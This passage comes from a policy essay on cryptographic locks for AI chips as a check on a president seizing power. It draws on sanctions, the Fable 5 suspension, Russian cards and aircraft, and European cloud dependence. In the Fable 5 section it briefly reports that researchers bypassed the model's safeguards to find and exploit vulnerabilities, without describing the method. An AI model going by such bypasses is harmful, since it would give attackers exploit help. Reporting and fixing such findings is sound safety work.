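If a block requires all three governments to refuse, each waits until it is fairly sure the others will, but if one refusal is enough, each hopes another will refuse and take the blame. The earlier example assumed that each foreign keyholder refused 70% of the time whatever the others did, so requiring all three to sign gave a 97% chance of blocking the power grab. But a government that expected the others to refuse 70% of the time would do better to sign. If all three reasoned this way and settled on the same probability of refusing, each would refuse only about 37% of the time, and the chance of a block would be about 75%.

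Allies could avoid some of this by agreeing beforehand on what would make them all refuse. They would then be making a single decision, which has the same weaknesses as putting all the foreign keys under one government. Some cryptographic schemes also produce a joint signature that doesn't reveal who signed, so the president might not know which government to punish for refusing. This would make refusing less risky, unless someone leaked who had refused.

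### Partners who fear the host

These studies may well understate how willing the keyholders would be to act. The governments studied were mostly punishing weaker countries that posed little danger to them. France would have been safe even if Niger's colonel had stayed in power for decades. MacAskill, in his note for Forethought, expects members of a joint AGI project to demand checks and balances because each fears that the others could disempower it. He also warns against assuming that countries close to AGI would behave as they do today, since they might risk losing all their power. On this view, Japan or the Netherlands would refuse an American president to protect itself, even if it cared little about American democracy.

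*Regional sanctions and the struggle for democracy* (Hellquist and Palestini, 2021) reports that regional organisations around the world increasingly use sanctions against member states in democratic crises. But von Soest and Wahman's data cover only sanctions by the United States and the EU, so they can't show how smaller allies would treat a much stronger partner.

Fear could also make allies sign. In the example above, a government under the weakest quorum would refuse once it thought each of the others had a 63% chance of refusing. If blocking the power grab were worth 50 to each government instead of 10, that threshold would fall to 28%, but it would return to 63% if the host could also retaliate five times as hard. An ally that expected the president to win might want to be among the first to sign, just as soldiers in a coup join the side they expect to win.

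The allies also mainly fear what the host might do to them. A president who wanted to cancel elections at home could promise the other members to respect their votes, their chips and their borders. If they believed him, they could protect themselves by signing, and his own citizens would lose the protection the veto was supposed to give them. But they might not believe him, since a president who has just broken his own constitution is unlikely to feel bound by a promise to an ally.

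## Cases where the keyholder's own government decided

A regulator, company or retired judge who holds a key to Norland's compute is subject to a government that might make the decision for them. That government can order them to withhold a signature they would have given, and Norland then loses its compute for reasons that may have nothing to do with a coup. It can also order them to sign, or trade the signature to Norland's president for, say, a naval base. The president then keeps his compute during a power grab that the keyholder wanted to stop.

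A government can get a keyholder to cut off foreign users in several ways. Sanctions make it illegal to serve a named person or company, and export controls require a supplier to get permission before providing its product to foreigners. An official can also give a direct order to an agency or contractor, or make an informal request to a company that wants to avoid trouble. There are recent examples of each, but none involves a lock on chips.

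### The prosecutor's email

In November 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In February 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British lawyer. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to Khan. One of those companies was Microsoft, whose software the court used.

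In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account, that he had moved to the Swiss provider Proton, and that his British bank accounts were blocked. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Microsoft later told the New York Times that it had consulted the court about the decision and had since changed its policies. It said that four ICC judges whom the United States sanctioned that June had kept their accounts. The court said publicly that it was taking steps to keep working despite the sanctions, but said little else.

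Everyone agrees that Khan lost his account, but they dispute how far the court took part and whether disconnecting its prosecutor amounts to cutting off the court. If the court went along with the disconnection, perhaps to protect everyone else's service, that is a worrying precedent, because an institution that held a key to Norland's compute might also drop a sanctioned keyholder to keep the rest of its staff working.

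In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. Microsoft said it saw no obstacle to serving the court in future. The switch would make the court's email depend less on how an American company interprets an American order, but it would not affect Khan's bank accounts.

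Under an expiring licence, foreign government sanctions that shut down a keyholder's accounts and devices would have the same effect as his refusal, because he couldn't send a signature. Such sanctions can't produce a signature, so they are better suited to stopping a country's compute than to keeping it running.

### A refinery in India

In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to withdraw them. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off, before the court had ruled, and said it was talking to the European Union about keeping them running.

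Microsoft is American, so the government that mattered here was a foreign one. A company with customers and staff in Europe has a lot to lose there, whatever its home government thinks. If a company held one of Norland's keys, the government of every large market where it did business might have some influence over whether it signed.

The European Union also didn't need to give Microsoft an individual order. If several keyholders lived or did business in one jurisdiction, sanctions on the operator of Norland's data centre might make all of them refuse at once, since signing its licence could count as a prohibited service. This would make a block much more likely when their governments wanted to stop a coup, but also when they were in a dispute over oil.

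### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

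A government decision clearly caused the suspension, but the reasons for that decision are disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the decision followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government's letter, which Reuters obtained, cited a danger that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026). Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had already gained access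 to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), answered questions in Congress about the letter. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, he would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences, don't have to approve this kind of private letter. The United States could therefore act quickly. It restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, whereas it took 98 days after Egypt's 2013 coup to announce a broad suspension of military aid to the country.

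The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*) notes that the exemption extended to their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

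By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Beyond fixing this flaw, it had promised the government early access to important new models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for government research. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick, in the letter ending the controls, noted Anthropic's agreement to work on "protocols and standards" for future models. Anthropic describes the promises partly as a continuation of earlier cooperation, so it's hard to tell how many of them were a condition for getting its models back.

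Foreign users and their governments had no formal part in this. The European Commission's spokesman said only that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. But the episode is weak evidence of how a host would respond to losing compute, because Fable 5 had been available for three days and no hospitals depended on it.

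A host would also want to know in advance what might cause a refusal. Hoefer distinguishes two standards a government might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, which might cover nearly every frontier model. He finds no published standard that links test results to restrictions. If the keyholders' government decided case by case, even a perfectly democratic Norland would have some reason to prepare for a refusal.

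### Requests and punishments

After a government has publicly used a power over one company, a request may be enough to make another comply. OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without any published order. In late June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that at the government's request the model would go first to selected partners whom the administration had approved. OpenAI complied but said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

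Both companies were withholding something because their government wanted them to. In an earlier dispute, the government penalised a company for withholding its approval. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked the Defense Department to agree not to use its models in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would label the company a risk to the national supply chain. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems.

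One court permanently blocked a major designation against Anthropic, but an appeals court upheld another that lets the Defense Department remove the company's products from its systems. The disputed terms were part of a contract negotiation, and Anthropic had no lock that could have enforced them against the Pentagon. Still, this is the closest recent case to a government forbidding a refusal. A keyholder could expect similar treatment if it refused to sign for a president its own government supported, and it might be punished for months before a judge ruled on the matter.

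The dispute also bears on MacAskill's plan, in which the United States is the host. An American company would be a poor guard against an American president, and a foreign company that sold most of its products in the United States might not be much better.

### What governments ask for in return

At the end of February 2025, President Trump and President Zelensky of Ukraine argued on camera at the White House. Within a week the United States had paused military aid and then intelligence sharing, as CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed on 5 March. The satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukraine's accounts in a programme that supplied images. American officials linked resuming support to progress towards peace talks. On 11 March, at a meeting in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a thirty-day ceasefire, and the United States said it would lift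 the pause immediately.

The United States thus withheld something that an invaded country needed every day, and restored it within about a week of confirming the pause, once it got the concession it wanted. Ukraine might have accepted the ceasefire anyway, but the sequence shows how readily a government can use a cut-off as a bargaining tool. Norland's president could bargain too, by offering the keyholders' governments something they wanted more than his removal.

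*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with G42, an AI company aligned with the Emirati government. G42 owns the data centres, but Microsoft runs the cloud service inside them under American export conditions. Disputes go to arbitration in London rather than to Emirati courts. G42 agreed to keep out Chinese customers. It also removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, though the agreement required neither. Under a wider preliminary deal, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly receive up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there.

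The main conditions Chavez describes concern China and the security of the technology, and he notes that neither the Emirates nor Saudi Arabia is a democracy. An American keyholder might therefore be under pressure to keep signing for an autocrat who stayed away from Huawei. Strategic loyalty is also easy for a president to offer during a power grab, since he gives up no power at home by doing so.

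In November 2026 the United States extended its control to some chips already in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under a new rule, the owner or operator must get American permission before using covered chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is roughly equivalent to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies there.

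The rule is a legal obligation, and a data centre that ignored it would keep running. If the same chips had locks, the United States could enforce the rule by refusing to sign. It might then be hard to reserve the lock for coups, because officials would already have another use for it.

BIS issued the rule, but according to the announcement (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. A treaty could therefore name an expert agency as keyholder and still leave the real decision to the president's advisers.

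### Who else could hold the keys

Spreading the keys over rival jurisdictions would stop any one government from controlling enough of them. How much this helps depends on what the governments do. Suppose Norland's licence again needs four signatures out of five, the two domestic keyholders always sign, and any two of the three foreign keyholders can block it. At an ordinary renewal, each foreign government has a 2% chance of ordering a refusal for purposes of its own. During a power grab, a keyholder left alone refuses 70% of the time, but a government that forbids refusals half the time brings that down to 35%. (All these numbers are invented.)

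| | One government controls all three foreign keys | Three governments decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewal blocked for a government's own purposes | 2% | 0.1% |
| Power grab blocked, no government interferes | 70% | 78% |
| Power grab blocked, each government forbids a refusal half the time | 35% | 28% |

Spreading the keys gives Norland a lot of protection from any one government's whims. It also gives Norland's citizens a little more protection from their president if each keyholder is more likely than not to refuse, but reduces that protection if each is likely to sign. It therefore works much better against blackmail by one keyholder than against indifference among the keyholders.

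The table also assumes that the governments don't cooperate. Rivals such as the United States and China would seldom order a refusal together, but they could make a deal to each sign for the other's friends. The president could bargain too. He needs only two of the three foreign signatures, so he could approach the two governments that asked for the least. If one of them was authoritarian, it might not object to what he was doing.

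If an international body with legal immunities held the key, its host country couldn't lawfully search its offices, seize the signing device or have a court order its staff to sign. But the ICC's immunities in the Netherlands didn't prevent American sanctions, which worked through the companies that served its prosecutor. A body that held a key would need to sign without a foreign cloud service and pay its staff through banks that would keep serving them. Neither seems impossible for a small organisation that signs one document a month.

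Immunity also wouldn't protect the body from its own members, who would appoint its head and fund it. A majority of them might prefer good relations with Norland to a confrontation. If they could instruct the body to sign, one political decision would replace several separate keys. Even if they couldn't, the body might avoid taking sides, as ICANN did over Russia's domains in 2022.

Private keyholders would not take instructions as part of their jobs. A retired judge's government would need a law or a threat to make her sign. But the sanctions against Khan reached him personally, although he was a British citizen working in the Netherlands with a large institution behind him. A judge on her own might give in sooner. Keeping the keyholders' names secret would reduce this pressure, but Norland could hardly be expected to trust people it couldn't identify, and intelligence services might find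 them anyway.

Some writers prefer to restrain the keyholder's government directly. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by The Decoder, wants Europe to secure access to American models through contracts, tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* warns that home governments may coerce AI companies into serving their foreign policy, and recommends formal agreements between like-minded states to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cut-off.

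These proposals could protect a legitimate government from blackmail, but they would also help a president who was seizing power. He would claim any guaranteed right Norland had to its licences, and any trade threats that deterred foreign governments from cutting Norland off would protect him too. The guarantee would need an exception for power grabs, and the parties would have to agree on who decided when it applied. Even then, a company's promise to fight an order in court would be of limited use, since the chips would stop when the licence expired, even if the case was unresolved.

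### Refusals that stay private

All these cases are recent, and the people who described them often had something at stake. Microsoft wanted to keep European customers, and Anthropic wanted its models back. Three days after the Fable 5 order, Hoefer wrote that almost everything in the public record was secondhand. Later documents could change the account of who decided what, particularly in the ICC's case.

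These are also the cases that somebody made public. The letter to Anthropic was private, and the public learned of it that day because the company had to explain why its models were no longer available. A company with fewer users might have complied without an announcement. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Nobody outside the government can say how many such letters there have been, or how many companies changed their plans after a telephone call. Some companies may also have talked officials out of a request and had little reason to publicize it.

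Cut-offs attract attention because somebody loses a service, but when a government forbids a refusal, the service keeps running, and users usually have nothing to notice or reporters to investigate. If an official had persuaded one of Norland's keyholders to keep signing, the only visible sign would be another valid licence. The public cases therefore can't show whether governments order refusals more often than they prevent them.

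## What users did after a foreign cut-off or the fear of one

Nayara Energy and the users of Fable 5 got their services back within weeks, so they never had to find a permanent replacement. Russian banks and airlines did have to, and their experience since 2014 is some of the best evidence on the single-use argument, the claim that a kill switch loses its force once somebody has used it. China and Europe provide a different test, because most users there have only feared a cut-off.

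### Russian payment cards

In March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and MasterCard abruptly stopped processing payments for three Russian banks because of American sanctions. The two networks accounted for 95% of Russian card payments, according to *Russia launches its own national card payment system* (2015), a bulletin from BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute. On 16 April the Russian cabinet decided to build a national payment system under a company controlled by the central bank. *Central Bank to Create National Payment System From Scratch* (Hobson, 2014) reported a plan to finish it in six months with technology from two existing Russian systems.

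Parliament then required all card payments made inside Russia to go through the new system. A foreign network that processed them abroad would have to deposit so much collateral with the central bank that its Russian business would lose money. Visa and MasterCard had until the end of March 2015 to move their processing, but were still moving it in May. The first cards of the national brand, Mir, came out on 15 December 2015 (Bank of Russia, *Payment card Mir and commemorative coin*, 2015), almost 21 months after the cut-off.

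Few Russians wanted a Mir card until the government made public employees and welfare recipients use one, according to Fortune (2022). At the end of 2021 Mir still had only 25.7% of the market (Interfax, *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%*, 2026). But market share was a poor measure of Russia's dependence, because even a Visa card payment in a Moscow shop now went through a Russian switch, and Visa could no longer block it.

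Both networks left Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Mastercard (2022) announced that cards from Russian banks would no longer work on its network. The next day it added that the central bank's switch handled all domestic payments and that Mastercard could not block them, so Russians could keep using their old cards at home. *Cards are gone, plastic remains* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that these cards still had almost 17% of the market in May 2026, although their security certificates from the foreign networks had lapsed. The lapse evidently made no difference, because Russia owns the system that checks the cards. Similarly, a chip's expiring licence would not stop the host from using the chip if the host ran the system that checked the licence.

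Mir was a much worse substitute abroad. The Bank of Russia acknowledged in *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022) that Russians could no longer use their foreign-brand cards outside the country or in foreign online shops, and that they had lost Apple Pay and Google Pay. Turkey, Vietnam and several former Soviet republics accepted Mir at first. Then the United States threatened sanctions, and in September 2022 all five Turkish banks that handled Mir dropped it, according to American Banker's *U.S. sanctions threat zaps Russia's homegrown Mir cards in setback*. Uzbekistan's national processing centre and Kazakhstan's biggest bank did the same. In February 2024 the United States sanctioned Mir's operator, and most Kazakh banks then stopped serving the cards, according to Interfax's *Most Kazakh banks not servicing Russian Mir cards due to sanctions*.

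Within Russia, the evidence for the single-use argument is about as clear as we could expect. A cut-off of three banks in 2014 led the government to remove the foreign networks' power over domestic payments, and when those networks left eight years later, shops saw little disruption. The evidence is less clear outside Russia. Turkish and Kazakh banks gave up Mir to keep their access to the American financial system, even though they had just watched the United States and its allies cut off a large economy. If seeing a cut-off leads others to escape the power behind it, these banks should have welcomed Mir.

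Russia also removed the veto without breaking any technology, because the foreign payment networks moved their processing themselves when it threatened their profits. A host with a large market could try the same with chips, by letting suppliers sell there only if a domestic agency received enough signing keys to renew every licence. Keyholders would have to expect this pressure years before any coup, when the danger would seem remote and refusing would cost the suppliers a lot of money.

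### Aircraft that Russia kept

Russian airlines were much less prepared. The analysts Cirium estimated that they had 777 leased aircraft in February 2022, 515 of them from foreign companies, according to Vedomosti's *«Аэрофлоту» нужно $100 млн для завершения страхового урегулирования по бортам* (2026). The day after the invasion, the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave lessors until 28 March to wind up existing leases. Lessors started asking for their aircraft back the next day.

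*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), an English judgment on the lessors' insurance claims, reconstructs what the Russian government did almost day by day. On 27 February newspapers reported the prosecutor general's warning that helping a foreign organisation act against Russia's security could count as treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. On 2 March the aviation regulator told airlines to report any demand for an aircraft's return. On 4 March its regional offices urged them to register their foreign aircraft in Russia. On 5 March the regulator advised airlines to stop flying abroad, where lessors might have the aircraft detained. A ban on exporting aircraft took effect on 10 March, two weeks after the invasion.

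On 12 March Bermuda, where lessors had registered many of the aircraft, suspended the airworthiness certificates of those operating in Russia. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let the Russian regulator issue its own certificates, and under the rules that followed, airlines could re-register aircraft without the lessor's consent. The aircraft had legally needed Bermuda's certificates to fly, but this foreign-held veto existed almost entirely on paper because Russia could replace them with its own.

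The lessors recovered some aircraft that were outside Russia. AerCap, an Irish company, stopped one from leaving Turkey but failed to hold two in the Dominican Republic. The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, said on 22 March that Russia had lost 78 aircraft in this way and had moved almost 800 to its own register. Those moved to the register must include many owned by Russian lessors. He told a parliamentary committee that without the leased aircraft the country would have no aviation, and admitted that "we took someone else's property".

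In court, insurers disputed whether the airlines or the government had caused the loss, because different policies covered the two causes. The court blamed the export ban, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's press summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The case concerned 147 aircraft with an insured value of over $4.5 billion, including some engines. Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* puts the whole loss at more than 400 aircraft and $10 billion.

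Russia later paid for about half of the aircraft it had kept. In these "insurance settlements", the foreign lessor gives up its claims and a Russian state company usually becomes the owner. Airlines completed 145 of them in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025, according to Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026). The government set aside almost 297 billion roubles from its National Wealth Fund for 162 aircraft. In September 2025 Aeroflot, the largest airline, expected to pay $1.1 billion for another 36, or about $31 million each. That is roughly the average insured value in the London case, though the aircraft differ, so the comparison is loose. An aircraft without a settlement can still fly inside Russia, but its former owner may have it detained elsewhere, so the lessors kept some leverage over flights abroad for years after the seizure.

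UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing* reports that 407 of the 515 foreign-leased aircraft were still in Russia by November 2026, and that airlines had settled claims on 202 of them. It also reports a draft decree that would let airlines keep the rest until the end of 2028.

### Flying without the makers

The sanctions also banned parts and maintenance, but that ban took much longer to have an effect. 4 Pump Court (2025), a set of barristers' chambers, noted that most of the aircraft in the London case were still carrying passengers in Russia in June 2025, more than three years after the cut-off. A year later, the newspaper Kommersant counted 130 idle aircraft among the 673 at Russia's eleven main airlines, or 19%, compared with about 10% in a normal summer. The count appears in UNIAN's Ukrainian report *У росіян "став" кожен п’ятий авіалайнер*.

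The Aeroflot group had about 11% of its fleet on the ground, compared with 29% for the other airlines. The newest models were the worst affected. S7, Russia's biggest private airline, could not use 32 of its Airbus A320neos because it had trouble maintaining their engines, and Ural Airlines had parked all eight of its A321neos. Older aircraft were presumably easier to keep flying because Russian mechanics knew them better and could find more used parts.

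Safety seems to have suffered too. Rzeczpospolita's *Rośnie liczba awarii samolotów rosyjskich linii lotniczych* (2026) cites an estimate by Novaya Gazeta Europe and a specialist channel that technical incidents disrupting flights rose fourfold in 2025, to 800. These are opposition and unofficial sources, and part of the rise could come from better reporting. But the head of Russia's state aviation inspectorate also described a "systemic problem" with falsified maintenance records and unauthorised repairs. He said violations had grounded more than 480 aircraft, about half the fleet, at some point between 2023 and 2025.

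The Russian government wanted to replace the foreign aircraft with domestic ones. Factories were supposed to build 127 between 2023 and 2025, but airlines and other civil operators received 13, according to Antena 3's *Rusia restaurează avioane vechi de 30 de ani*. In October 2025, 67% of the fleet was still foreign-made, and the industry was bringing Soviet-era aircraft up to 30 years old back into service. The official count in the same report, 1,088 working aircraft out of 1,135, is far more favourable than Kommersant's. The two counts cover different fleets and dates, and an aircraft that is officially in operation may not fly.

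In the bargaining model, the host loses the use of its compute after a refusal and regains it only after T months. Russian airlines, by contrast, could fly their aircraft from the first day of the cut-off, because nothing in the aircraft checked whether the owner still agreed, but the aircraft then slowly deteriorated. A ban on spare parts would therefore be nearly useless against a president who needed his compute for only two years. It would matter more to one who expected to rule for twenty, and more still if his newest chips were the hardest to keep running.

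### Suspected switches in AI chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export rules. The regulator referred to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence that the H20 had a backdoor. A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a public post that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and argued that such features would help hackers.

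Chinese officials were soon reported to be discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. Fear of a kill switch cannot explain the whole fall, because the United States had blocked H20 sales from April until the summer. China also had other reasons to steer buyers towards its own chipmakers, and a security scare could have been a convenient way to do that.

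The calls in Congress that the regulator mentioned were for the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method the Act might use. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. A ten-millisecond round trip through optical fibre, for example, means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. This method can't stop a chip from working, but it requires the chip to prove its identity to someone abroad, which a remote licence would also require.

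In March 2026, a US House of Representatives committee approved a version of the bill by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says this version did not oblige companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and let them count some existing security practices toward compliance. But Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* quotes supporters as saying it would require location verification. A foreign buyer who read both would have struggled to tell what future chips would do.

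According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's version of the annual defence act that November included the bill and two others on China, though the Trump administration had not endorsed them. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to put all three in the final text, but Congress had yet to vote on it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes a requirement that exported advanced chips carry either location tracking or some way of monitoring the owner's inventory, but no account mentions a compulsory off-switch.

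Nvidia has meanwhile moved some way towards the chip tracking it used to resist. An industry group it belongs to had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a Senate hearing in December 2026, the company announced that "neocloud" customers (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the chips are. This doesn't contradict Reber's denial, since software that reports a location is not a kill switch. But it will do little to reassure a government that suspected Nvidia of serving American policy.

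China was still buying from Nvidia in late 2026. Eastland reports that Nvidia had stopped selling the H200, the best chip the United States would license for China, and had told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found smugglers had also brought $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. Some Chinese companies were evidently more worried about losing access to Nvidia's chips than about what might be inside them.

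### Europe's plans and migrations

European governments have had several warnings, including the loss of the ICC prosecutor's email account and the suspension of Fable 5. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a July 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan notes that even close American allies were calling for AI compute from other suppliers. She warns that relying too much on export controls could encourage rival supply chains. Her evidence includes the Biden administration's January 2025 rules capping chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew them, but she thinks they had already shown other countries that the United States was willing to control their access to compute.

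Most of the European response so far has been plans. In February 2025 the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion of public and private money for AI, including €20 billion for very large data centres that it calls gigafactories. In April it promised a law on cloud and AI development and set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. That October it invited bids to supply EU institutions with up to €180 million of "sovereign" cloud services over six years. In January 2026 the French government announced that its civil servants would replace American video-conferencing tools such as Microsoft Teams with a French one by 2027.

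Completed moves are much smaller and mostly involve office software. The best documented is in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which in October 2025 finished moving its administration's more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs, after about six months. But the state had decided to leave Microsoft's office software in 2024, before most of the warnings above, and wanted to save on licence fees as well as become more independent.

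These moves had not visibly changed the market as a whole by July 2025, when the research firm Synergy estimated that European companies held about 15% of Europe's cloud market and Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70%. American suppliers have also adapted to keep their customers. In January 2026 Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, with European staff, as part of a planned investment of €7.8 billion, much as Visa and MasterCard moved their processing in 2015 to keep their business. But Amazon's European cloud still belongs to an American company, which a court or a president in the United States might still be able to pressure.

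Even a data centre with a European owner will usually need American chips. The Commission wants each gigafactory to contain about 100,000 advanced AI chips, and no European company makes a close equivalent of Nvidia's. The money may therefore make Europe less dependent on foreign operators but more dependent on the foreign chips that would contain any lock.

### How well the single-use argument fits

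| | What users depended on | What set off the response | Response and time taken | Quality of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian cards | Foreign networks with 95% of card payments | Cut-off of three banks in 2014 | Domestic processing in about a year, a national card in 21 months | Good at home, poor abroad |
| Russian aircraft | 515 aircraft from foreign lessors, and the makers' parts | Sanctions in 2022 | Export ban in two weeks, payment for about half over the next three years | The same aircraft in worsening condition, and 13 new domestic ones |
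| Chinese AI chips | Nvidia's chips and foreign chip-making machines | Export controls, and suspicion of hidden switches | Official discouragement within weeks, replacement still incomplete in late 2026 | Domestic chips, weaker than Nvidia's best |
| European cloud and software | American companies with most of the cloud market | Fear, after cut-offs of a few people and firms | Spending plans within months, few large migrations | Good for email and documents, poor for AI chips |

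Users who only fear a cut-off seem to announce plans quickly but replace services slowly. Europe is the clearest example, since hardly anyone there has lost a service. This fits the bargaining model if the expected chance of a cut-off is modest and replacement is expensive. China faced real export controls as well as the fear of a kill switch, so we can't tell how much the fear alone would have done.

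The warning in 2014 helped Russia with payment cards but not much with aircraft, although the government had eight years to prepare in both cases. By 2022 Russia had a working payment system but still depended on Boeing and Airbus. Over the next three years, with much stronger incentives, it produced 13 new aircraft. The products themselves probably explain most of the difference. A payment system needs computers, software and rules for banks, and a government can impose those rules by law. An aircraft also needs parts such as jet engines, which can't be produced by passing a law.

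Advanced chips look much more like jet engines. China has put close to $100 billion into its semiconductor industry through one state investment fund, according to Egan, but still imports chipmaking machines. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of them, expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026. The machines need regular servicing, and one of the three bills before Congress at the end of 2026 would require foreign companies to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing. A host that tried to rebuild by making its own chips might then face a second foreign veto, this time over its factories.

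Better software can partly make up for missing chips. Egan cites research estimating that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a host could train a model as good as its old one with an eighth of the compute. That would help Norland's president if he had kept a small stock of unlocked chips, although his rivals abroad would have improved as well. The estimate covers training a model, not running one.

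None of these users had equipment that locked them out, as a locked chip would. The Russian cases are therefore good evidence of how a determined government behaves when it loses a foreign approval, but very weak evidence of how long it would take to defeat a lock.

Successes and dramatic failures also get more attention than users who carry on as before. Russia's central bank has publicised Mir, and Ukrainian newspapers readily report how many Russian aircraft are grounded. Reporters had no reason to cover a bank that kept using Visa after 2014, or a ministry that renewed its Microsoft contract after reading about the ICC. We know about the Turkish banks that stayed dependent on the American system only because they had to drop Mir to do so. Many more users probably stayed, so the recorded cases likely exaggerate how often a cut-off drives people away.

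The Russian card case is still a warning to keyholders. The 2014 cut-off put limited pressure on three banks and did not get Crimea back, but because of it the foreign networks lost their power over domestic payments in Russia long before the full-scale invasion. If governments used their keys to Norland's compute to win a trade dispute or punish one company, the keys might no longer work by the time a president cancelled an election.

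## Sovereignty and digital colonialism in law, scholarship and policy

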